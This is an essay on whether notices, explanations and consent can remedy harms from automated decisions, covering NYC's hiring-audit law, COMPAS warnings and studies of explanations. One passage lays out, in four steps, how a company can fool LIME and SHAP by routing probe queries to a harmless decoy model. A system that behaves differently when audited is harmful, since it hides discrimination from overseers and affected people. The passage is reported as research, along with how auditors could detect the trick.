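This case tests the dignity argument more cleanly than the case of the courier who really did cheat, because only the decision-maker changes. It still depends on the reader sharing the intuition. Huq, who doubts that there is any general right to a human decision, could ask what the defendant has lost apart from a ceremony. The authors accept that the benefits of such a system might outweigh the failure. They suggest that a company representative may owe some people this attention, but they don't say whether a courier is one of them.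 If she is, a better notice can't give her that attention.

### Are human experts any easier to read?

The worry about a double standard applies here too. If nobody may use a method whose rules are hidden, it seems that nobody may use human judgement either, since doctors misread test results and employers let race affect their judgement without noticing.

Grant and colleagues accept much of this. If there is reason to think that a human would use forbidden evidence or make avoidable errors, they say, that is also a reason not to rely on that human. But a decision-maker has a third option, an interpretable model, which is simple enough for an expert to see what rules it applies. They cite research in which even simple linear models often predict better than human experts, and other research in which interpretable models do about as well as black boxes. They also suggest, without settling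 the question, that the case against humans may be weaker than the case against black boxes, because people may have at least some insight into what evidence influences them.

The reply is effective against black boxes, but it does little for anyone who wants a human to establish the facts, because a simpler machine would still do much of that work. An interpretable fraud score would miss the closed bridge just as a black box would, although the company could at least see that road closures weren't among the score's inputs.

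### Five conditions for repair

The refused applicant got her loan because the notice arrived in time, gave the real reason for the refusal, and pointed to something she could act on. The bureau and the lender also both responded when she acted, and she could still use the loan when it came. If any of these conditions had failed, she would have had an explanation but no usable loan.

For disclosure to repair a harm, the harm has to be reversible. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whose failed housing check Huq discusses, had earlier applied for a job at the Red Cross. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* describes how her rejection revealed a criminal charge for making and selling methamphetamine that belonged to another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. Knowing what went wrong is of little help in getting the job, because employers and landlords rarely reverse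 a decision when a background report turns out to be wrong.

Notice has to arrive in time for the person to act on it. In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment when he left treatment. The manager of the complex had him screened with CrimSAFE, a product that reports whether a prospective tenant has a disqualifying criminal record. It reported that Mikhail had one, though he had never been convicted of a crime, and the manager turned him away. The report gave no date, charge or outcome, so the manager couldn't have told Arroyo the reason. By the time she learned the reason, according to Rubel and colleagues, it was too late to do anything meaningful.

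An explanation has to give the real reason for a decision. When a model is too complicated to describe, engineers can build a simpler model that imitates its results and explain that one instead. Vredenburgh relies partly on such techniques to keep the burden of explanation manageable. Suppose the simpler model matches the fraud software on 950 of 1,000 account closures. In the other 50 cases it would have kept the account open, so it can't explain the closure. Even in the 950, the two models' results may be based on different factors. If the company tells a courier that she lost her account over long detours, when the software closed it because of her phone, she will stick to the shortest route and may lose her next account as well.

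Vredenburgh agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, go further and call explainable AI "fool's gold". They prefer interpretable models, though they admit that these may sometimes be less accurate. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract the explanations people want from automated systems, or at least that they can do so without great difficulty.

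Disclosure helps only if the person subject to the decision can act on what she learns. Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All of the applications involved personality tests, and he was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Because Behm had bipolar disorder, the score was evidence of possible discrimination, but he still had no reasoning to dispute. His father, a retired lawyer, saw what the score might mean and filed a complaint with the federal agency that deals with job discrimination. Most applicants with the same information would have done nothing.

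Somebody also has to respond when a person points out an error. After the Red Cross rejected Catherine Taylor, she found at least ten more companies giving out false reports about her. One of them, PublicData.com, refused to correct its errors, although she had gone to the right company and could prove the facts. Its stated policy was that it "will NOT modify records in any database upon notification of inaccuracies".

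These conditions can partly substitute for one another. If the courier learns about the problem before her account closes, a good answer may prevent the closure, so it matters less whether a closure could be undone. Foodinho's couriers could reply in time to prevent a permanent closure, but not in time to avoid losing earnings while suspended.

When all five conditions hold, disclosure mainly resolves the complaint that the decision was mistaken. It is less able to resolve the complaint that the rule was arbitrary. If the courier's phone counted against her, the company can tell her so promptly and truthfully, and a manager can read her protest with care, but her account will stay closed unless the manager is prepared to change the rule or make an exception. If she complains that nobody heard her, a notice inviting her to reply helps only if somebody reads the reply before deciding. A notice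 can do more about the complaint that nobody is accountable for the decision, provided it names a person who really is.

### Information that repairs nothing

Rubel and colleagues give a reason for a company to disclose information even if it can't meet the five conditions. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to shape one's own beliefs, desires and attitudes by evaluating them. A person needs information for cognitive agency even if she can't act on it.

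Carmen Arroyo, for example, might reasonably have wanted to know whether her son had done something she had never heard about. A courier who did cheat might want to know that the company caught her cheating and didn't simply dislike her. Knowing wouldn't get either of them anything back, but their interest in knowing gives an explanation some value even when the decision was correct. This interest is close to the goal of respecting the person, which Vredenburgh's right doesn't rely on.

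Rubel and colleagues call the claim to such information defeasible, meaning that good enough reasons can override it. Companies usually offer two.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies object that people would use disclosed information to game the system, and that competitors would use it to copy the system. Cofone and Strandburg think both objections apply much less often than companies claim.

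They define gaming as strategic behaviour that wins someone a favourable decision she doesn't deserve, at a cost to society. A courier who learns that missed shifts lower her excellence score, and stops missing them, isn't gaming anything. Disclosure makes gaming seriously worse, they argue, only when four things are true together:

- The score is a loose enough stand-in for what the company cares about to leave room for manipulation.
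- The company discloses something that the courier can change to her advantage.
- Changing it is worth the trouble.
- The change improves her score without making her any more deserving.

Suppose the software flags every route more than 20% longer than the shortest one. If the company publishes that figure, a cheat can make every trip 19% longer, and all four conditions hold. The company has a good reason to keep the figure secret, but a much weaker reason to hide from a blocked courier which trip led to the block, since she can't ride it again. Couriers who shared information might eventually work out the threshold. Uber drivers did something similar when they used online forums to find ways around the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the software, which made gaming the system harder but must also have made it harder for honest drivers to rely on what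 they knew.

The usual argument for trade secrets is that secrecy gives inventors time to earn back their investment. With most products, competitors can limit that time by taking the product apart or inventing something similar. Cofone and Strandburg point out that competitors can rarely do this with decision systems, because the results are scattered among thousands of people and only the company can see them all. The company may also have gathered the data cheaply, as a by-product of its ordinary business, so it can get a long period of secrecy for a fairly small investment. The argument fails completely when a government builds a system itself, because the public has already paid for it.

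Both excuses may also serve the company's own interests. A principal-agent problem arises when someone (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has different interests and can hide what he is doing. Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that make these decisions as agents of the public, to varying degrees. The delivery company's interests might differ from the public's. If other couriers are waiting for work, closing an honest courier's account costs the company little, while missing a cheat costs it money. It may therefore choose a threshold that catches more honest people than the public would accept, and it would have good reason to hide the results.

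Cofone and Strandburg suggest starting with information that nobody could exploit, such as how often a system makes each kind of mistake and about whom. In the invented example of the two shifts, publishing the gap in wrongful closures between day and night couriers would not help anyone cheat. If most night couriers were, say, recent migrants, Cofone and Strandburg would presume from such a gap that the company must disclose more, unless it could justify itself. The company might have to show only an auditor the details that cheats could use.

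This is a sensible alternative to publishing everything or nothing, but it assumes that somebody knows which of the closed accounts belonged to honest people. A company that never investigates its closures has no such error rate to publish, and a rule that punished bad figures might encourage it not to investigate. Also, a welfare office more clearly acts for the public than a delivery company does.

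### What an explanation takes for granted

A perfect explanation of the courier's closure might give the date of the trip, the route, the extra distance and the threshold. It would let her argue about the bridge but not about whether the company should be following her all day, because the explanation takes the tracking for granted.

In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems of automated decision-making?* (2025), Hannah Smith of the University of Copenhagen objects that calls for transparency treat the trouble with automated government decisions as a shortage of information. A welfare office can meet the formal demand by explaining why it refused someone a benefit, but the applicant may still not learn where the data came from, what the private supplier stood to gain or what biases the designers built into the system. Several public bodies and companies may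 have shared in the design, so even a detailed account of the error may not show who is responsible. Smith also worries that people will take the paperwork as proof that the office has obeyed the law.

Smith is surely right that explaining a power doesn't justify having it. No amount of disclosure answers the courier's complaint about power, and neither did the arguments about human judgement. Smith also suggests that transparency draws attention away from such questions, which is harder to assess. The article, a short opinion piece, doesn't describe a government that would have reformed a system if it hadn't been able to publish an explanation instead. Publishing how a system works could equally give critics material for a campaign against it. Smith would keep transparency, but also wants citizens to take part in decisions about automation and the public to monitor the results.

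### Could anything else work without it?

Defenders of disclosure can grant nearly all of this and reply that every other remedy depends on disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban: "Individuals cannot correct inaccurate decisions if they cannot see the incorrect data". The same seems to hold for larger complaints, since nobody can campaign against a rule they have never heard of, or show that a court used random scores if the court hides them. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a related argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar that those who govern must exercise power in a way that people can widely know about and challenge, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

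Even the proposed alternatives to explanation seem to need some disclosure. Elanor Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, but outsiders can do that only if someone releases them. A duty to explain can also change how a company makes decisions. Grant and colleagues note that US lenders typically use interpretable models, since a black box would make it difficult or impossible to give applicants the legally required reasons. In that case, the disclosure requirement influenced the design of the system, but field evidence is needed to establish whether notices usually have such effects.

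The reply is persuasive as long as it doesn't specify who has to be told. The courier herself needs to know that her account was closed to contest the closure. But a rule requiring a person to look at the evidence before any suspension would protect her even if she had never heard of the rule. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an auditor or a court, would have to be able to check that the company followed it.

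Whoever checks a disclosure may also need the power to demand proof. In the Amsterdam drivers' case, Uber's claim of human review failed only on appeal, when the court examined the evidence for it. A notice telling each driver that a human had reviewed the case would only have repeated the claim the court rejected.

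## What happens when notices and explanations are required in practice?

In July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 made the city the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law is a good test of disclosure because researchers, and later state auditors, searched for the documents that employers were supposed to publish.

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistics to score, rank or sort people for hiring or promotion, if it replaces human discretion or substantially assists it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for an employer that uses such a tool:

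- Every year, an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website.
- It must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to ask for another selection process or an accommodation.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. Illinois has been stricter since January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers there must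 give notice and must not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

Under New York's opt-out, an employer must tell candidates how to request another process but doesn't have to provide one unless a different law, such as disability law, requires it. A candidate who dislikes the software may have no option except to apply elsewhere. The law relies on informed job seekers avoiding employers with biased tools, and on employers buying fairer ones in response.

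### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large field study of the law. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, they counted 14 reports and 12 notices.

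The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. The audit reports they did find were typically PDFs of tables with little explanation, and the researchers judged that none explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. But the law itself is the main reason the figures are hard to interpret.

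An employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. Suppose two companies rent the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight in hiring decisions, and an interview and work experience 30% each. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. The law covers the first company, because the score counts for more than any other criterion, but not the second. An applicant can't see those weights, and the law gives her no formal way to challenge the employer's view of them.

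An outsider can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing audit. If 5 employers out of 100 publish an audit, the law may cover only those 5, or it may cover 80, of which 75 are breaking it. The researchers call this "null compliance". They add that an employer may never have heard of the law, may still be waiting for an auditor, or may have hidden bad results. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' e-mails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

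An employer that left hiring entirely to software couldn't use the argument about weights, because the law always covers decisions that rely only on a score. But the researchers found no vendor selling a tool that fully replaces human discretion, so their evidence concerns software that assists people. An applicant would find it just as hard to tell that nobody had read her application.

The published audits may also overrepresent good results. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a violation, but publishing a bad ratio could help somebody bring a discrimination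 case that costs far more. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, but a disclosure law is unlikely to bring many to light if publishing them could cost an employer more than the fine.

### Checking the people who had already disclosed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

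The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the quality of audits and the independence of auditors. No court has tested these findings. The 32 companies were on the list because they had published bias audits, so the review mostly covered employers that had disclosed something. A disclosure law most needs to reach employers that don't disclose their use of AI, but the department had particular trouble identifying violations by these employers, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

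The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to study why so few people complained. The department's approach may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) says a new commissioner has a larger budget and more staff, and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities.

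### Warning the judge

Job seekers in New York can at best avoid a tool. A judge who receives a risk score can give it less weight, so warning her might do more good. Wisconsin has relied on such warnings since 2016.

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation, and gave Loomis six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

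Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score, because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. The court answered that he could check the information used to calculate it. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him, and he was free to argue that the resulting score was wrong. That would help him if the police had recorded somebody else's arrests under his name, but not if the program gave arrests too much weight, because he couldn't see the weights.

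Loomis also objected that COMPAS can identify a group of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person. The court agreed that a sentence resting mainly on the score would raise a constitutional problem, but thought that a judge who considered the score along with other evidence would know more about the individual. Loomis's last objection was that the program took his sex into account. The court thought this made the predictions more accurate, and found that he hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex.

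The court therefore allowed the scores, within limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether somebody goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. And any report containing a COMPAS score has to state these limits and warn the judge that:

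- the company has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change;
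- its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but it's not obvious how they would. A judge who learns that scores may be too high for minority offenders doesn't learn how much too high, or whether the score is wrong for the man in front of her. She might ignore the score, lower it slightly, or use it as before and believe she has been careful.

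Loomis's own case doesn't show whether a warning changes how judges use risk scores. His report already said that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence anyway, and the judge cited them. The judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without them, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given them little or no weight. If so, neither the scores nor the warning affected the sentence.

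Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin cautions in an experiment, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty real past cases in which it was known who had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who reoffended. Putting the warnings into plain language made little difference. In one version, which combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the machine less, but they tended to depart from its advice when it was closer to the truth.

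The participants were lay people deciding on bail, and trained judges might behave differently when passing sentence. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the court's expectation, and it suggests the expectation is wrong.

### Does an explanation help the person who receives it?

People usually like explanations. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment with 267 participants about loan decisions, varying whether the bank gave an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result. Explanations made participants rate the information they received as fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. This suggests that having a human involved may not be what people mainly want, although the participants were judging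 a scenario and had no real loan at stake.

A high fairness rating doesn't show that the explanation was good. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that an empty reason, which researchers call a "placebic" explanation, can work nearly as well as a real one. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to skip the queue for a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was just "because I have to make copies".

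Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with software in 2019. Thirty people used a program that recommended food, and placebic explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The study was small, and its result may not hold when more is at stake than a meal. In the photocopier experiment, the empty reason had no effect when the person had a large stack to copy: 24% agreed whether they heard that reason or none at all, compared with 42% for the real one. A courier who has just lost her income may likewise read the e-mail more carefully than someone choosing lunch.

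Even people who read explanations carefully can struggle to understand them. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of an imaginary bank's automated credit decisions under the GDPR. The explanations came from standard techniques, one of which showed how much each fact about the applicant had pushed the result up or down, while others gave counterfactual explanations. In nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers couldn't say that any one of the techniques complied with the GDPR. The experts judged whether an explanation was lawful largely by whether it would help the customer exercise her rights.

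Nine specialists can't represent the legal profession, and no bank customers took part. But the explanations were meant for ordinary customers, who would probably find them no easier than data protection lawyers did.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model worked and others saw only its answer. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its answers, but seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes. The researchers suspected that participants had too much information to take in.

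These participants used the model but were not subject to its decisions. The courier, who knows about the bridge, could spot the mistake without understanding the software. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on reviewers to catch errors by looking at a model's workings than against giving explanations to the people affected.

### Effects on the people who disclose

Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published *The transparency dilemma*, a set of 13 experiments on people who admit to using AI in their work. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less if he disclosed using AI in grading. Trust fell across several kinds of work and with various wordings of the disclosure, but it fell even more when somebody else exposed the person's use of AI.

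So people who admit using AI lose trust, and those who are caught lose more, which means that anyone who doesn't expect to be caught does best to say nothing. An employer in New York whose applicants couldn't get a complaint through to the right department had little reason to expect to be caught. But the experiments don't show that the loss of trust was a mistake. If the professor's software graded badly, students were right to trust him less. The experiments also looked at people who use AI as a tool, and a company that openly automates all its decisions may get a different reaction.

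Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated in 2005 in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins, which they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked at the jars more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The advisers who benefited from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they did worse with the disclosure than without it.

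The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their listeners to discount what they say, and may also feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. The same team found the effect again in 2011 with estimates of house prices. But in 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers refuse the conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to refuse it, and their advice was less biased.

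None of the participants in these experiments were running a fraud score, so applying the results to automated decisions takes some guesswork. A delivery company that has warned couriers that its software makes errors might feel entitled to make more of them, or it might be embarrassed by the warning and fix the software. If the later result applies here, the company's response depends partly on whether it has a practical way to avoid the errors it would otherwise have to disclose.

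A company can also avoid embarrassment by giving a false explanation. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how in 2020, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME is a common tool for explaining a model that is too complicated to read. It takes one person's case, makes many slightly altered copies and watches how the model's answers change. The altered copies often look unlike any real person, and an unfair company can take advantage of that:

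1. It builds a model that discriminates by race.
2. It builds a second model that uses only something harmless.
3. It trains a detector to tell real cases from LIME's artificial copies.
4. It sends real cases to the first model and artificial ones to the second.

Real people get the racist decisions, but LIME mostly queries the harmless model, so its explanation looks harmless. In tests on several datasets, including one of COMPAS scores from Florida, the researchers hid the discrimination from LIME's explanations. SHAP, one of the techniques State and colleagues showed to their legal experts, was harder to fool but could still be fooled. The legal study assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful.

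The demonstration shows that such a trick is possible, not that companies use it. Because the model still discriminates when it decides real cases, an auditor with those decisions could find the discrimination by comparing the results for each race, but an applicant with only her own explanation could not.

### When disclosure did work

The best evidence in favour of disclosure comes from credit reports. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their own reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found and disputed an error that might have affected their credit score, and roughly four in five of them got at least one report changed. Of all participants, 13% saw a score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

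Those corrections were real, but each participant had an expert to help read the file and prepare the dispute. Most refused applicants don't have that help, so the study doesn't show what happens when they only receive a letter.

Publicity can also lead companies to improve their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again, and their 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, reported that all three companies had released new versions and that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named, misclassified 31%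 and 23% of darker-skinned women. The three named companies might have improved anyway, and five companies are too few to rule that out, but the difference between those named and those not named suggests that publicity may have helped.

Even Local Law 144 seems to have changed at least one employer's behaviour. *Null Compliance* describes a company that said it used automated hiring tools more widely but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That could count as a success, since some applicants presumably got a human decision, but the company could equally have preferred giving up the software in one city to showing anyone how it performed.

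These results support a fairly narrow conclusion, which is that disclosure seems to work better when the discloser doesn't control what comes out and somebody is able to use it. Consumers corrected their credit reports when they could see the underlying records and a bureau had to deal with their disputes, and the face-analysis companies improved their products after outsiders measured them and published the results. But New York let employers decide whether they had anything to disclose, and Wisconsin gave judges warnings without the information they needed to act on them. Even where disclosure worked, it improved accuracy and reduced bias but didn't give people more of a chance to be heard.

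## When can a person's consent make an automated decision acceptable?

Agreeing to a decision changes a person's rights, while being told about it does not. An operation, for example, would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this the "moral magic" of consent. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes her best-known line: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". If consent can do the same for automated decisions, a company that has a courier's agreement may not need to involve a human in decisions about that courier at all.

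### What the magic consists of

Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) describes consent as a power that people exercise by an act of will. A homeowner, for example, can remove the barrier that kept a visitor out by nodding. Hurd's later essay, *The Normative Force of Consent*, sorts accounts of consent into two groups. In the first, consent only prevents the person who gave it from complaining later about an act that may still be a serious wrong. In the second, consent removes the obligation that the act would have breached, so the act no longer wrongs that person.

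Consent can make an automated decision acceptable only if it amounts to permission. If a courier has merely lost her right to complain, the company may still have wronged her. Hurd adds that even permission may not be enough to make an act moral. A bank that lends to a gambler may be behaving badly even if he understands the terms and wants the money.

Consent has this effect only if it is valid. Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge of Carnegie Mellon University discuss the traditional conditions, competence, information and voluntariness, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2021). Automated decisions give reason to spell out two more, specificity and the chance to withdraw. For somebody who applies for a loan, the five come to roughly this:

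- Competence: she has the abilities of an ordinary adult and isn't, for instance, drunk or confused.
- Information: she knows that software will decide, what it will decide, broadly what data it uses and what happens if it makes a mistake.
- Voluntariness: nobody threatens her, and she can refuse without losing something she can't reasonably do without.
- Specificity: she agrees to this use of her data. Letting software decide on her loan doesn't let the bank use the result to set her insurance premium.
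- Withdrawal: she can change her mind while it still makes a difference. For a loan, that is until the answer comes. For a courier whose fraud score the company keeps recalculating, it is as long as she works there.

People who click through a sign-up screen often fail to meet several of these conditions, but it helps to start with someone who meets them all.

### A borrower with two routes

A woman wants $8,000 to repair her roof. Her bank offers her an automated answer within a minute or a loan officer's answer in three days, at the same interest rate. The bank's website lists the information the software uses and warns that the software sometimes refuses people who would have repaid. She reads this and, worried about rain, chooses the software, which turns her down.

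The applicant can hardly complain that nobody heard her, because the bank offered to have a person consider her application and she preferred a quick answer. She can hardly complain that the bank treated her as a data point either, since she knew it would compare her with other borrowers and could have avoided that by waiting. The refusal leaves her with a leaking roof, and it was a mistake if she would have repaid the loan, but she had agreed to risk such a mistake.

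Her consent doesn't cover everything the software might do. She agreed to an assessment of her credit, so if the software refused her because of her phone model, a factor the website didn't mention, the decision is still arbitrary and she didn't permit it. Agreeing to let a machine decide also doesn't mean she agreed that nobody at the bank would be responsible for the result.

The example depends on the loan officer being a real alternative. If that route cost two percentage points more, she would pay up to $160 a year in interest to have a person judge her. If it took three months, the rain would come before the decision, leaving her no real choice. There is no obvious point at which the extra interest or delay becomes too much, but a bank that wants to rely on her consent has good reason to keep the two routes similar in rate and speed.

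The bank must also be prepared to accept a refusal. Dempsey, a legal philosopher, argues that consent creates a permission, which changes the moral quality of an act when the other party relies on it, but not when that party acts without regard to the consent. Suppose the bank runs the same software on everyone, and applicants who ask for a loan officer get the software's answer three days late. On Dempsey's view, it is doubtful that the borrower's consent changes anything, because the bank would have done the same without it.

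### Why not simply require a human?

A law requiring the bank to use a loan officer for everyone would deny the borrower the fast answer. Doing this for her own good is paternalistic, because she is an adult who understands the choice, and it is her roof. It also defeats the purpose of asking her, since a choice is worth little to a person if others override it whenever she picks the automated decision.

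She might also have good reason to distrust the loan officer. Imagine that the bank wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants at these rates:

| Creditworthy applicants refused, out of 100 | Software | Loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady salary | 4 | 5 |
| Steady salary and a foreign-sounding name | 4 | 12 |
| Irregular income | 15 | 5 |

Wrongful refusals would triple for people with foreign-sounding names if a law required a human decision, and for people with irregular incomes if the bank used only software. Letting each applicant choose the route that is better for her keeps wrongful refusals at 4 or 5 for everyone.

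The figures are invented, and the argument depends on applicants knowing them. The bank also ought to stop its staff from discriminating, so that nobody has to avoid them to get a fair decision. But until it does, a ban on the software would make the victims of that discrimination suffer for the bank's failure to stop it.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) helps explain why the borrower might resent such a ban. It gives three kinds of reasons for wanting things to depend on our choices. The first is instrumental, as when a diner who orders her own food is more likely to get what she likes. The second is representational, as when a present means more because the giver picked it. The third is symbolic, as when teenagers feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes, because it implies they aren't competent to choose. The borrower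 has an instrumental reason to want the choice, and a symbolic reason to object if a regulator decides she can't be trusted with it.

In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, Scanlon says that restricting people's freedom for their own good is likely to seem justified if four conditions hold: the wrong choice would probably lead to a serious loss, the circumstances make choosing a poor way to avoid that loss, the choice expresses little about the people making it, and the tendency to choose badly is so common that the law doesn't single out any group as inferior.

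The borrower's case fits this badly, because she risks a refusal and can try another bank. The courier's case fits it much better. By agreeing to let software close her account, she risks losing her income overnight, and she has to agree before she can know whether the software will misread one of her trips. Few people express their character by choosing to let software dismiss them, and many people besides couriers skip the terms and conditions. Scanlon says that people need not resent laws on wages and hours as they might resent a law that mocked their tastes. A ban on closing accounts automatically looks more like a law on hours.

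### The woman who climbed the fence

The sixth chapter of Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) develops the lectures into an account of when people must bear the results of their choices. Its main example is a town that has to dig up and move hazardous waste to keep it from seeping into the water supply. The work will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of anyone nearby who is sensitive to them. The officials choose a remote new site, put high fences and warning signs around both sites, wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks when few people are about, and tell everyone to stay indoors.

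Two people still get hurt. A man goes for his usual walk because, despite the leaflets, broadcasts and sound trucks, he never heard about the danger. A woman hears the warnings, becomes curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to watch.

Most people feel that the woman has less to complain about. On what Scanlon calls the forfeiture view, this is because she knowingly chose to face the danger and so gave up her right to complain; the choice itself settles who is responsible. Lawyers express this idea in the maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, "no wrong is done to someone who is willing."

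Scanlon prefers the value-of-choice view, on which the town owed its residents reasonable protection. A warning, like the fence, is one form of protection, because people who know about a danger usually avoid it. The woman has no valid complaint because the town gave her a good opportunity to stay safe and did everything else it could reasonably do. The walker never got that opportunity. If he has no valid complaint either, it is because the town did as much to reach him as anyone could expect.

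Cases in which a person never makes a decision support Scanlon's view. In one, a gym is closing and tells its members that it will give away anything left in the lockers after April 1. A member means to collect his shoes but forgets. He never decided to give them up, but the gym may still give them away. Having the choice seems to matter more here than whether he made one.

The views lead to different conclusions if the town takes too few precautions. Suppose it uses open trucks at midday, leaves the pit unfenced and puts up a sign that says "Toxic dust. Enter at your own risk." A resident reads the sign and takes the short way to work. On the forfeiture view, she has accepted the danger. On Scanlon's view, she can reply that covers for the trucks would have been cheap and that the sign was a poor substitute. The warning in the original case may have had the same wording, but it was enough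 only because the fences and covered trucks had already made the danger small and easy to avoid.

### What the courier got with the warning

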